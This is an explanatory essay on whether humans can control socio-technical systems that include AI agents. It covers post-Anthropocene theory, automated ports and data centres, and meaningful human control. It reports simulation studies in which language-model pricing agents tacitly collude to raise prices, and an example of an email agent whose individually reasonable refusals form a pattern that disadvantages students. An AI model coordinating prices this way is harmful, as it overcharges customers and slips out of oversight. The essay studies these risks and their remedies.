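# Can humans stay in control of socio-technical systems that include AI agents? The post-Anthropocene concern

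## What is the post-Anthropocene concern?

The post-Anthropocene concern is the worry that large technological systems will come to run without people directing them. These systems include ports, power grids, stock markets and data networks, and software already makes most of the moment-to-moment decisions in many of them. The question is whether people, individually or collectively, can still decide what these systems do, correct them when they go wrong and stop them, and whether people will keep that ability as AI agents take over more of the work. Writers on design and architecture named the concern in the 2010s. Philosophers, engineers and AI researchers have studied much the same question under other names.

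Global Container Terminals runs a semi-automated container port in Bayonne, New Jersey. The writer Geoff Manaugh toured it in April 2015 and described the visit in *Machine Landscapes* (2019), a collection edited by the architect Liam Young. Algorithms determine where each container goes, and cranes carry it there. An operator in a control room takes over only when a crane comes within 3 metres of a container. Using a joystick and a closed-circuit screen, the operator guides the crane for ten seconds at most, and then the screen goes blank until the next container arrives a minute or two later. Truck drivers at the gates have to leave their cabs and stand on pressure-sensitive pads, because the cranes overhead will not move until sensors register a driver's weight. The stacks change so fast that Manaugh's guide, who had driven through them the day before, could not find the way back to the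 office.

On an ordinary day, no one at Bayonne decides where a given container goes. But somebody chose to build the terminal this way, and the company could presumably change its rules for stacking containers. Whether the port is under human control therefore depends on which people and which decisions one asks about.

Researchers would call the terminal a socio-technical system, meaning people, organisations and technologies that shape one another and produce results together. Bisconti, McIntyre and Russo (2024), in *Synthetic Socio-Technical Systems*, trace the approach to Eric Trist and Günter Ropohl and stress that a society guides the design of its technologies, which then reshape that society. They add the word "synthetic" for systems in which artificial agents take part in social interaction much as people do. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts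 through software or machines, with little or no human input between steps. Ordinary port software places containers by rules that someone wrote, but an agent running the same yard might be told only to cut waiting times and would have to work out the rules itself.

### The Anthropocene and its successor

The Anthropocene is a name for the period in which human activity is a main force shaping the Earth. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer proposed it in 2000. Had it been adopted as a formal unit of geological time, it would have ended the Holocene, which began 11,700 years ago. In *The new Geological Age that never was*, Bertolami (2026) recounts how a working group spent more than a decade on the proposal and in July 2023 chose the sediments of Crawford Lake in Canada to represent the new epoch.

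Geologists then rejected the proposal to make the Anthropocene a formal epoch. The responsible subcommission voted 12 to 4 against it, with 2 abstentions, where approval needed 60 per cent (Institut Botànic de Barcelona, 2024). The International Union of Geological Sciences (2024) confirmed the result on 20 March. According to the University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision*, members of the working group had contested the vote because of procedural irregularities and missing scientific counter-arguments. Even the bodies that rejected the epoch expected the term to stay in use, and the International Commission on Stratigraphy's *Joint statement by the IUGS and ICS* calls it "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system".

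Here, the post-Anthropocene means a possible period in which technological systems, rather than people, are the main influence on the planet and on society. The term has never had any formal standing in geology, although it sounds like the name of the next epoch. *Challenging the Assemblage Dictum of the (Post-)Anthropocene*, an essay in the Russian design magazine Strelka Mag, points out that natural science has not developed the idea, which is "more about architecture and design". The 2024 vote therefore doesn't weaken the idea, but Earth science doesn't support it either, so it has to be judged on the case made for it.

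### Bratton's trace effects

The term in this sense comes mainly from Benjamin Bratton, a design theorist in California. In *Some Trace Effects of the Post-Anthropocene*, Bratton (2013) proposed it to replace "post-capitalism", which he found too narrow. In his view, an economic order is ending, and so is humans' position at its centre. He describes the new period as a parasite that already lives inside the present, so an observer can look for its traces now.

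One trace Bratton describes is that companies running worldwide computing platforms have taken on jobs that used to belong to states, such as establishing legal identity and drawing maps. He reads the conflicts between Google and China from 2008 onward as a clash between two kinds of sovereign. Mobile phones add to an enormous archive of pictures, and he suggests that the most lasting use of these pictures may be to future artificial intelligences. Governments also increasingly monitor substances as well as people. Bratton cites airport body scanners, a sensor network that Cisco and NASA proposed for measuring carbon and heat across the planet, and a wall paint his own centre worked on that detects traces of explosives. He cares less about what such designs express than that they alter the world "without our supervision, oversight or guidance".

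That phrase sums up the concern, but the examples do not really support it. People run Google, Cisco, NASA and a university laboratory. The examples support the weaker claim that machines now sense and sort on too large a scale for any person to follow each step. Bratton acknowledges that his traces may be "just fleeting tendencies", and says he cannot tell.

He does not sound worried either. He writes that the best possible news is that if "we" survive the Anthropocene, it will not be as humans. He also allows that the energy demand of planetary computing could starve its host before anything new can grow.

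Bratton's 2019 sequel, *Further Trace Effects of the Post-Anthropocene*, appeared in Young's collection and is easier to picture. Its central idea is the human exclusion zone, an area that people stay out of so that machines can work quickly without hurting anyone. Factories have long had such zones. Bratton expects them to spread into cities, with driverless vehicles taking the streets, people getting something more like parks, and farming and manufacturing moving to automated land at the edges. He also expects machines to talk to one another in plain language, so that a car would tell a garage door in words to open.

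The sequel's more interesting argument is about side effects. Bratton says the decisive consequences of a design are usually indirect, and gives an example suggested by his ten-year-old son. Driverless cars would reduce road deaths, which are a primary source of organs for transplant. The loss of those organs might speed up the deregulation of gene editing and lead to farms of modified pigs grown for their organs. Each person or firm sensibly directs one part of this process, but no one intends the overall result. This is a better reason to worry about direction than empty streets are, though it isn't specific to machines, since markets and laws have always had unintended effects too.

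By 2019 he had become more guarded. He writes that each trace effect is "revelatory in some ways and catastrophic in others", and that the post-Anthropocene "we" make may turn out to be a biochemical catastrophe if the present steering continues. By writing "we", he gives people much more influence over the outcome than the 2013 essay did.

Bratton's critics have pressed this point. His book *The Stack* (2016) describes the world's computing as an "accidental megastructure" whose users are as likely to be robots or scripts as people. In his review, *Architectures of Managerial Triumphalism*, Scannell calls this a post-Anthropocene geography and asks who is supposed to be running it. Bratton thinks large-scale climate engineering is more or less inevitable. Scannell writes that if it arrives before anyone has properly debated it, the outcome looks like a planetary dictatorship, and he wonders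 whether it would be Google's or Mark Zuckerberg's. This is a strong objection. A world directed by a handful of executives may feel the same to everyone else as a world that nobody directs, but people can complain to executives, and governments can regulate and tax them.

### Parren on control and Young on empty buildings

Eric Parren wrote about control more directly than Bratton had. In the abstract of *The Emerging Post-Anthropocene* (2016), a short chapter in a book on the ethics of the information society, he argues that the spread of sensors and processors is building a planet-sized feedback system. As artificial intelligence improves and spreads, "we are slowly handing over control of this system" to a machine intelligence unknown to us. He thinks the intelligences that run the system might soon influence the Earth's geology and ecosystems more than direct human activity does. His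 tone is uneasy, but he doesn't call for resistance.

A feedback system measures a condition, acts on the measurement and then measures again, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. The person who sets the thermostat controls the temperature, even though the thermostat does all the measuring and switching. Parren's two trends, more sensors and more widely used AI, are good evidence that machines are taking over the measuring and the acting, but more sensors would not show whether machines are also choosing the goals. Similar pictures of the planet have other names. Peter Haff's term "technosphere" refers to a worldwide network of technologies, and *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) quotes his definition at length. James Lovelock's term "Novacene" refers to a coming age of hyperintelligence.

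Young took the word from Bratton and applied it to buildings. In his introduction to *Machine Landscapes*, he writes that the most significant architectural spaces in the world are now "entirely empty of people". He means server farms, distribution warehouses, unmanned ports and industrial farms, where the dimensions, air and lighting suit equipment rather than people. His main example is Facebook's data centre in Prineville, Oregon. Young walked through halls of 4,000 servers each, switching off the lights as he left because no one was still inside, and learned that one engineer could maintain 25,000 servers a day.

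He welcomes these sites, which he insists "are not warning signs", and has no interest in fears about lost jobs or machines out of control. He thinks they offer opportunities "precisely because we can stay away". He wants architects to stop trying to reclaim such places with green walls and juice bars, and to start designing for hard drives and laser sensors. This fits a little oddly with the end of his introduction, where people press their faces to the windows of an empty control room.

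### How empty is the machinery?

Young mentions a few technicians who wander the aisles at Prineville and wait for something to do. Taylor (2019), an anthropologist who spent much longer in data centres, found many more workers. *The Data Center as Technological Wilderness* draws on his fifteen months of fieldwork and interviews in the industry between 2015 and 2017. The facilities he studied had staff on site around the clock, every day of the year. Keeping them running took cleaners, security guards, maintenance workers, service technicians and disaster recovery officers, among others. Even the so-called lights-out centres, which are meant to run unmanned, needed people to come in regularly to inspect and service them.

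Taylor also explains why the public imagines otherwise. A photographer who worked for the industry told him that most clients do not want their workers in the pictures, because a man in jeans fixing a server "ruins the vibe". The photographer repeatedly had to ask technicians to step out of the frame. The head of a cloud company said that human error is the top cause of data-centre failures, so the less human a building looks, the safer it seems to customers. The emptiness is partly a sales technique, and a writer who relies on such images will overestimate how empty data centres are.

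Taylor doesn't claim that the sites in his fieldwork represent the industry. He notes that Google tends to show its staff in its publicity, and he grants that data centres employ few people for their size. He also warns that the people he found there might soon play a far smaller part. His evidence, now about a decade old, rules out the description "entirely empty", at least for the mid-2010s, but is consistent with "nearly empty".

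A strike at Rotterdam, Europe's largest port, showed how much the few remaining workers can matter. Fortune (2015) described the new APM terminal on the port's Maasvlakte 2 extension as fully automated, but workers called lashers still have to fasten containers to ships and release them. On 8 October 2025 the lashers stopped work over wages, and their union said that no container ship in the port could be loaded or unloaded, as Maritime Professional's *Harbor Pilots Protest Pension Reforms, Rotterdam Port Container Traffic Disrupted* (2025) reported. The strike affected the APM terminal, among others, according to Maritime Optima's *48 hour lashing strike brings Rotterdam container operations to a standstill*. The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Container Ops Remains at Standstill as Lashers Extend Strike* (2025) reports that two days later ships were queuing and the strikers voted to continue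 indefinitely. The International Transport Workers' Federation (2025) puts their number at 700.

The standstill was partial. Work continued on barges, trains and trucks, which need no lashing, according to a terminal operator cited in Axxess International's *Rotterdam Labor Dispute Causes Renewed Port Delays Across Northern Europe* (2025). Still, automation had reduced the workforce and, for the time being, concentrated its leverage. No ship could be unloaded without these 700 people, so they had more power over the port than a much larger number of replaceable workers would have had.

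A review of Young's collection on the architecture website Archinect observes that these buildings are deliberately uninhabitable, yet designed "absolutely towards the service of human needs". The servers at Prineville hold people's messages and photographs, and the containers at Bayonne hold what New Yorkers have ordered. Bisconti and colleagues make a related point about AI, arguing that humans are always in the loop in one way or another. Their reason is that people design, build and regulate even the technologies that now act only on other technologies, such as trading programs that buy and sell without anyone's intervention.

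This is true, but people can be in the loop in this sense without having control. A regulator who approved a trading program five years ago counts as in the loop, but may be unable to affect what it does today. A system can also serve people's needs without being under their control.

### The co-pilot

Bratton has since shifted his focus from buildings to AI agents. He directs Antikythera, a research institute for the philosophy of computing. In 2026, the institute invited papers for a journal issue on societies of humans and AI agents. Antikythera's *Agentworld* foresees hundreds of billions of human and artificial minds, with the vast majority of socially significant exchanges taking place between agents. It calls agentic machine intelligence "a co-pilot of the Anthropocene and whatever comes next".

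This is a more modest claim than the one from 2013, since a co-pilot works alongside another pilot. In this picture, humans and agents adapt to each other, and each becomes part of the other's environment. The tone is curious and mostly welcoming, with the proviso that people need new concepts before they can steer any of this. The document sets out a programme for future work and explicitly makes no predictions, so it is not evidence that any of this is happening. The metaphor also leaves open who has the final say when the two pilots disagree.

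*Agentworld* does make one useful practical observation, which is that an agent looks like a single character to its user but is made of separable parts. These are an AI model, a persona, a memory, a set of skills, tools, permissions, and the "harness", the software that connects them. If this is right, there is more than one way to control an agent. An operator who cannot change how the model reasons may still be able to take away the agent's permission to spend money.

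### The other post-Anthropocene

*Beyond Extractivism* (Best and Spangenberg, 2026), presented at a European geosciences meeting in May 2026, uses "post-Anthropocene" in nearly the opposite sense. It calls for a "humane Post-Anthropocene" in which societies respect the limits of the Earth system and give it time to recover. Best and Spangenberg contrast this with the view that human dominance gives humans the right to manage the planet by technical means, and they treat visions of AI-run economies as examples of that view. They therefore see AI as another expression of the wish for control, whereas Parren sees it ending human control of the planet.

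The philosopher Vincent Blok's use of the term falls somewhere between these two. *The Ontology of Technology Beyond Anthropocentrism and Determinism* (2022) describes the post-Anthropocene as a world in which humanity takes responsibility for the planet's life-support systems. Yet Blok also argues that technologies, more than humanity, make the worlds people live in. His example is the steam engine. Mills that ran on water power had to be near rivers, but steam made power portable, and railways, industrial plants and a new working class followed. In his reading, no one planned the resulting world, which "grows up behind our backs", a phrase he borrows. He also thinks that technology can free people and that new inventions could help bring about the post-Anthropocene.

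Blok's combination reveals a problem with the ecological use of the word. Anyone who hopes that humanity will look after the Earth assumes that humanity can decide what its technology does, and the technological use puts that assumption in doubt.

### Three separate claims

Much of the writing about the post-Anthropocene doesn't clearly separate three claims, though a person could accept any one without having to accept the next.

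One is that people are absent from the machinery. Their absence alone is little evidence that they have lost control, since the owner of an unmanned data centre can run it from another city.

Another is that people do not direct the machinery, meaning that they do not decide what it should do and correct it when it does something else. This can be true even where many people are present. Young's collection includes photographs of an Amazon warehouse in Rugeley, England, taken in 2011, and he calls the place an icon of the post-Anthropocene although it was full of workers. They walked up to 25 kilometres a shift along routes that software computed for them, and a manager described the arrangement as "human automation". The workers did not direct the system, but Amazon's management did, or at least it had chosen the software and could replace it. To show that nobody directs a system, one would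 have to examine its operators, its owners and the governments above them, and find that none of them had decided what it should do.

The last claim is that people could not regain direction if they tried. It is the most serious and the hardest to test, because a lack of intervention does not prove that nobody could intervene. The lashers of Rotterdam showed that people can still stop a highly automated port, though this caused queues and delays across northern Europe. But stopping a system is easier than making it do something different, and stopping it becomes more disruptive as more people come to depend on it. Bratton came close to this claim in 2013, when he wrote that no recognisable politics, with human beings as coherent agents in charge of their own history, could exist in the post-Anthropocene. He did not say how to test this, and neither Parren's abstract nor Young's introduction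 offers a test.

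## What makes a socio-technical system synthetic, and what would control of it consist of?

Whether people could direct a system again depends on what directing it would involve, and AI agents complicate the answer. Suppose two timber merchants sell to the same builders in one region, and each has an AI agent that buys stock and sets prices. When one merchant runs short of oak and the other has too much, the agents bargain over the surplus in written offers. Each agent also monitors the other merchant's price list and adjusts its own merchant's prices in response. Either merchant can switch off their own agent at any time, but neither decides what timber costs in the region.

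### From interacting through machines to interacting with them

Before the agents arrived, a buyer at Alder would have emailed a seller at Birch. The email system carried the offer, and at worst delayed or garbled it. In Bisconti and colleagues' terms, the two people interacted through a technology. Now Birch's agent writes the reply, so the buyer interacts with a technology. They argue from this shift that socio-technical systems have changed in kind. They call the agent a "quasi-other", the philosopher Don Ihde's word for something between a tool and a fellow human, but don't claim that people mistake it for a person. They leave out systems such as medical decision aids, which nobody treats as a social counterpart.

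Bisconti and colleagues describe the new systems using actor-network theory, an approach associated with the sociologist Bruno Latour. It treats people, machines and institutions as actors in one network without ranks. Anything that changes the relations among other actors counts as an actor, even if it has no consciousness or intentions. A map of the timber trade as such a network would include the owners, their agents, the companies that trained the models, the builders and the competition authority. Bisconti and colleagues think such a map can help policymakers because it shows several points where they could step in.

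They also find the theory too flat. The map records which actors affect one another but not how, and it gives no way to distinguish Birch's agent from Birch's owner or price list. Latour separates actors that change the network from those that merely pass things along, but the theory doesn't explain what puts an actor in one group or the other, which anyone who wants to change the price of timber would need to know.

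Their remedy is the "poietic agent", a concept that Russo, one of the three, developed in 2022 from the Greek word for making. A poietic agent processes information and, together with other agents, makes something new out of it. For AI, the important product is meaningful content, such as a story, an argument or an offer. Agents have this ability in different degrees. A typewriter has less of it than a word processor, which has less than a word processor with a built-in text generator. Older media could greatly change how far a message travelled, as Facebook did by amplifying some kinds of communication, but they barely changed what it meant. When Birch's agent writes that it will take forty beams if Alder holds the price until June, it makes a new proposal that no person wrote. Bisconti and colleagues hold that the agent doesn't understand its own words, but this doesn't affect their argument,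 since Alder has to respond to the offer either way.

So far, this only adds participants to society. The paper accepts that if AI systems made content as flawlessly as people do, a synthetic system would be an ordinary social system with far more agents in it. Its last step is that neural networks are imprecise and unstable, so their output can differ from human output in unexpected ways, and models trained on machine-made text may drift further still. This step is the weakest, because people don't write flawlessly either and models have improved a great deal since 2024. If the difference in kind between synthetic and social systems depends on these defects, it will shrink as the defects become less common.

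A better basis for the claim is that competent agents can also produce surprises. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), language models ran simulated firms and chose how much to produce and invest. The models were good at their task, picking the most profitable level of investment almost every time. Yet with five firms in the market, average prices were 12 to 32 per cent above the Nash level, which economists use as a benchmark for competition. At that level, no firm could earn more by changing only its own plans. The high prices came from how the models' choices combined, so someone who tested any one model alone would probably have missed the problem.

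### Floridi's three orders of technology

Floridi (2013), in *Technology’s In-Betweeness*, came at the place of people from another direction. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, observes that a technology always stands between a user and something that invites its use, as a hat stands between a person and the sun. He sorts technologies by what is on either side. Bisconti and colleagues write the result with arrows:

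| Order | Scheme | Example | In the timber trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | humans ← technology → nature | An axe, between a person and wood | A saw, between a sawyer and a log |
| Second | humans ← technology → technology | A screwdriver, between a person and a screw | A forklift key, between a driver and a forklift |
| Third | technology ← technology → technology | High-frequency trading, in which computers deal with computers | A message link, between Alder's agent and Birch's |

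The third scheme no longer includes the word "humans", so the third order seems to leave people out. Floridi writes that people are at most "on the loop", or else outside it as consumers and possibly unaware beneficiaries. He argues that a world of mechanical engines could not keep working after the last human left, but that one can already conceive of an automated computing system that would need no human interaction to exist and grow. He mentions the concern that such technologies will end up controlling human life.

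Some of his other remarks make the third order less alarming. He says that a technology's order depends on context, so the same computer can be first-order between a person and the water level in a reservoir and third-order between two other computers. He also says there is no fourth order, because any longer chain breaks down into groups of three. Alder's owner, for example, doesn't appear in "agent ← message link → agent", but she does appear one link along, in "owner ← agent → price list". The scheme can therefore show that people are missing from a link, but not that they are missing from the whole chain.

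### Why being in the loop is not enough

In reply to Floridi, Bisconti and colleagues insist that humans are always in the loop, as designers, developers and regulators. Federica Russo defended a version of this claim in a talk on the Center for Cyber-Social Dynamics Podcast, *Exploring the Future of Human-AI Partnerships in Knowledge Production with Federica Russo*. She said that people design the algorithms and can therefore decide how much autonomy to give them. Ramon Alvarado, a philosopher in the audience, objected that people build instruments to do what people cannot, in ways that people cannot, so better instruments leave their makers further behind. Russo agreed that a gap might open but said that people should then refuse it. She conceded that if she lost all control over what the machine did, "maybe that's not a partnership anymore". Her answer is sensible, but it treats keeping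 humans in the loop as a goal rather than a fact.

Having made a system doesn't amount to controlling it, because someone who directs a system can still change what it does by changing their mind. The company that trained the model behind Birch's agent influenced everything the agent does, but its staff probably have no idea what oak costs. If they came to believe that timber was too expensive, the price would stay the same.

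Being close to the machine doesn't guarantee control either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person can be present and able to intervene, yet influence only a minor part of the process. Or the person may know so little about what is going on that the job amounts to pressing a button when a light comes on.

### Setting goals, correcting and stopping

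A person who controls a system can set its goals, correct it and stop it. Someone can have some of these powers without the others, and Alder's owner doesn't have them all to the same degree.

She can easily set goals, for instance by telling the agent to protect the profit margin and keep regular customers. The difficulty comes when the agent acts on them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, warns of a gap between what someone meant by an instruction and how an agent interprets it while working. A human employee usually knows the firm's standards of conduct, but an agent may not unless somebody has written them down. Even then, it may weigh them badly against its other instructions.

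Correcting is harder, because the owner has to notice that something is wrong, work out how to fix it and have the means to do so. If the agents bargain in free prose, she may have to read a long correspondence to learn why Alder overpaid for oak. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents instead fill in fixed forms, with fields such as quantity and date, so that an empty field makes an agent stop and ask rather than guess. They also recommend logging both each message and what each agent inferred from it. These measures only help a person see what needs correcting.

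Stopping the agent takes the least understanding, since the owner can switch it off at midnight without knowing how it works. This is easier because the agent is separate from her. Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2025), in *Human-Artificial Interaction in the Age of Agentic AI*, contrast systems of distinct agents, which cooperate by agreed protocols, with "Centaurian" systems, in which a human and an AI fuse into a single decision-maker. A trader who had worked out every deal with an AI for years would find it harder to say what to switch off. Even when the agent is separate, somebody has to price the stock by hand after it stops, and the contracts that Alder's agent made on Monday still bind the firm on Tuesday. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest cancellation periods for high-value deals between agents.

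### Who sets the price of timber?

Reid and colleagues caution against assuming that a firm such as Alder runs a system with only one agent in it. Once a supplier or customer also uses an agent, the system includes a part that the firm doesn't govern. Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents interact in an open setting with no central authority. As a firm moves from the first case towards the third, more of the useful controls are out of its reach.

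In an example from Reid and colleagues, each seller's agent finds that rivals match any price cut, so cutting gains nothing, but that they often follow a price rise. Prices climb even though the agents exchange no messages and no owner asked for higher prices.

Simulations suggest that this can happen, but only under certain conditions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) compared "patient" language-model agents, which give weight to future profits, with "myopic" ones, which don't. Two myopic agents settled at about the Nash level and two patient ones at 22 per cent above it. The figure was 36 per cent with three patient agents, 11 with four and 3 with five. Pairing a language model with an older kind of learning algorithm prevented sustained coordination. The five-firm result from *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* was much higher, but firms in that market chose quantities rather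 than prices, so it remains unclear how many competitors are enough to prevent collusion. Two timber merchants with similar, patient agents would be close to the worst case.

Each owner here still has every power over their own agent, and some influence on the price level, since coordination weakened in the simulations when one agent was less patient than the other. Alder's owner could make her agent short-sighted and probably bring prices down. The patient agents also wrote out their reasons, which stressed avoiding price wars, so an owner who read them could discover the coordination. But Reid and colleagues note that the firms usually profit from such coordination while their customers pay for it. Owners therefore have no wish to switch their agents off, even though they can.

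The two owners could set the price level simply by agreeing on it, but that would make them a cartel, which competition law in most countries forbids. There is nothing wrong with a market in which nobody sets the price, since buyers usually do better that way. The public needs collective control over the conditions in which prices form.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested whether a regulator could have such control. Earlier experiments with GPT-4 had found that the wording of an agent's instructions could raise prices, and Garra found a milder version of the effect with the newer DeepSeek-V3.1. Adding a warning to the instructions lowered prices but left them above the Nash level. Reducing the agents' payoffs by the damages they could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to that level. An extra seller that entered the market at random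 had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the benchmark for such a market. The two most effective measures therefore changed the market rather than the agents' instructions. The evidence comes from a simulation, and Garra calls it preliminary.

| Power | Each owner, over their own agent | Each owner, over the price level | The public, over the price level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set goals | Yes, if the agent interprets them as intended | No | It can aim for competitive prices without choosing a price |
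| Correct | Yes, if the owner notices the problem | Partly, by giving up profit | Yes in simulation, through damages or a new seller |
| Stop | Yes | No, since the other agent carries on | It could suspend the agents, but timber would still have a price |

Even when people's interests don't conflict, each may be in full control of their own AI assistant and still not control what the assistants do together. In a test scenario from *Worse Together* (2026), four colleagues, each with their own assistant, share one delivery cart and a budget of $92. One of them has coeliac disease and has left a note about what to buy for him. The cart that follows his note costs $91.90, so a single extra item added by an assistant trying to help would break the budget for all four.

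### Tracking and tracing

The table shows who can do what, but not whether the regional price of timber is under human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a stricter test, devised for autonomous weapons, where many states and campaigners were calling for "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it meant. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both requirements to processes that run through machines and many people. They call the resulting conditions tracking and tracing, and regard both as necessary.

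Tracking means that the system's behaviour varies with the relevant human reasons. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and takes the form of a pair of conditionals:

- If the relevant people had sufficient reason for the system to do X, it would do X.
- If they did not have that reason, it would not do X.

Their illustration is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and seemed never to fail. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was detecting the snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A record of good results is therefore weak evidence of tracking. For example, Alder's agent may have kept prices low all year, as its owner wished, only because Birch was clearing out its stock.

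Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position both to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. That person need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but responsibility for the crash traces back to the decision to drink.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how tracing can fail even when everyone means well. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could easily happen with timber. The software vendor knows that the pricing agents' prices can drift upwards together but regards prices as the merchants' business. The merchants know that they are responsible for their prices but believe that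 the agents compete. Nobody both understands the problem and feels responsible for it, so nobody is likely to act in time.

Neither condition explicitly requires an off switch. In principle, a system that tracked people's reasons would not need one, because it would stop whenever they had good reason to stop it. But people want a switch in case tracking fails, so the power to stop the system matters more in practice than in the theory.

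### Whose reasons count?

The biggest difficulty with tracking is that the theory doesn't specify whose reasons a system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, and they accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad ends. The high price of timber tracks the merchants' reasons rather well, since they want profit and the price would probably fall if they stopped wanting it, but it doesn't track the builders' reasons. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a more recent restatement of the theory, also notes that tracking is not value-neutral. Somebody has to decide whose control matters before anyone can apply the test, and for a market that is a political decision.

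*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses the work of the philosopher Veluwenkamp, who raises a related objection. Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track the considerations that actually count for or against an action, not just those that motivate its owner. But some of these considerations may apply to everyone equally, as the reason to prevent suffering arguably does. A system could respond to them without responding to anyone in particular. A benevolent machine that nobody directed could therefore pass the tracking test, which would be an odd result for a theory of human control.

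Baum and colleagues answer that people have reasons because of their roles. A research leader has reasons as a supervisor of students and as a member of an institution with confidentiality rules, and her agent should track those reasons. This is convincing for a single agent with a single owner. They acknowledge that it limits the theory to cases where somebody has the relevant role. The theory therefore doesn't cover the price of timber, since nobody has the role of setting it.

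They also show how an agent can respond to every immediate reason and still fail to do what its user wants. In their example, an agent that manages the research leader's correspondence declines meetings, each time for a good reason. Over a week, most of the refusals fall on students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would reject this pattern if she saw it, but no single refusal reveals it. Prices can go wrong in the same way, through a series of small rises that are each defensible.

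An owner who had to approve every action would lose the benefit of having an agent, so Baum and colleagues want her to set the terms beforehand. She writes down the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the terms. They think this could help meet the European Union's legal requirement of human oversight. Alder's owner could, for example, have the agent call her whenever its prices had risen in step with Birch's for a month. If she wanted it, this would give her considerable control over her own agent, but she would still have none over Birch's.

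Another suggestion by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven is more useful for the price level. They argue that a driverless car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still remain under meaningful human control if it had its own lane. People can adapt the surroundings instead of the machine. A competition authority can do this for a market, and its role is to keep markets competitive. If the authority concluded that timber merchants were overcharging and raised the damages they could expect to pay, and prices then fell as they did in Garra's simulation, the market would be tracking a human reason even though no human had chosen the price. Tracing would still require someone at the authority to understand what pricing agents do when they interact.

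## Has large-scale technology already escaped human control?

The competition authority in the timber example can steer the market because it isn't one of the merchants. Since the 1950s, several writers have argued that nobody stands outside technology as a whole in this way. They think people lost control of it long before AI agents existed, because power stations, companies, government offices and the people who work in them had grown into a system that develops without anyone directing it. If they are right, AI agents are joining a system that people already couldn't control. Otherwise, the history of earlier technologies should show how people managed to redirect them.

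### Ellul and Winner

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that it has in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He used "technique" to mean every method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, including machines, administration and advertising. He thought that once efficiency is the standard, nobody really chooses any more. An engineer comparing two ways of making steel takes the more efficient one, and a firm that refuses loses business to a firm that doesn't. New methods also cause problems that require further methods, so technique grows without anyone planning it.

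The American political theorist Langdon Winner reworked the idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. For example, a utility might build a large power station to meet demand and then advertise electric heating to create enough demand for the station. Everyone at the utility acts deliberately, but the station ends up influencing what they want. Winner's version is easier to believe than Ellul's because it doesn't require people to stop choosing.

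### Haff's technosphere

Ellul and Winner wrote about society and politics. Peter Haff, who trained as a physicist and taught geology and engineering at Duke University, tried to put the idea on a more physical basis in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (Haff, 2014). His "technosphere" includes the world's energy, transport, communication and financial networks, its governments, factories and farms, and all their parts, including windows, tractors, office memos and humans. He calls it autonomous, meaning that people can influence it but it tends to resist attempts to compromise its function.

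That function is to find and extract energy, mostly from fossil fuels, and use it to keep the system and its parts going. In support of this, Haff makes a rough estimate that about 999 people in every 1,000 owe their existence to technological systems. The Earth supported perhaps 10 million people before large-scale technology, and 7.2 billion in 2014, when the number was approaching 10 billion. The industrial process that turns nitrogen from the air into fertiliser provides about 40 per cent of the world's dietary protein. World energy consumption in 2023 was about 620 exajoules, or roughly 2,400 watts per person, while a human body runs on about 100 watts.

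These figures show convincingly that most people could not leave, but they don't show who is in charge. A town can't do without its waterworks, but its council may still decide how to run them. Haff needs his six rules to argue that dependence implies loss of control. The rules are based on sorting a system's surroundings by size relative to the system. For a person, a transistor is much too small to handle directly, a car or another person is about the right size, and a city is much too large.

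Under the rule of inaccessibility, a large system can't act directly on one of its small parts. If you try to pick up a single cell of a fallen leaf, you get the whole leaf. In Haff's view, the technosphere reaches individuals only through things of their own size, such as phones, salespeople, police officers and utility bills. People therefore notice these things but overlook the system behind them.

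Under Haff's rule of impotence, most small parts of a large system can't noticeably affect it. A tax office that changed its policy after every complaint would soon stop working, so it has to be indifferent to individuals to survive. Haff allows exceptions, such as the 2003 blackout, when power lines in Ohio sagged into a tree and the failure spread until 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. Leaders are exceptions too. Some, such as Steve Jobs, help their system do what it needs to do, while others, such as Gandhi and Mandela, oppose it, which makes them malfunctioning parts as far as the system's operation is concerned.

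The rule of control comes from W. Ross Ashby's law that a regulator needs at least as many effective responses as there are disturbances to counter. A captain can command a warship because its designers suppressed every unwanted behaviour they could think of and gave the captain clear lines of command. Nobody designed the technosphere, so it has no similar position from which anyone could command it.

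According to the rule of reciprocity, two systems can interact directly only if they are similar in size. The rule adds little, and Haff himself notes that the six rules logically reduce to four. He uses this one mainly to explain why people overrate their influence. People designed most of the things they handle every day, such as cars and phones, and they assume that people designed the rest of technology too.

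The rule of performance requires most people to do at least some work that keeps the technosphere running, such as holding a job, paying taxes or bringing up children. A participant in Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere* argues that people serve infrastructure as much as it serves them, since they pay the electricity bill, add oil to the engine and fix the router.

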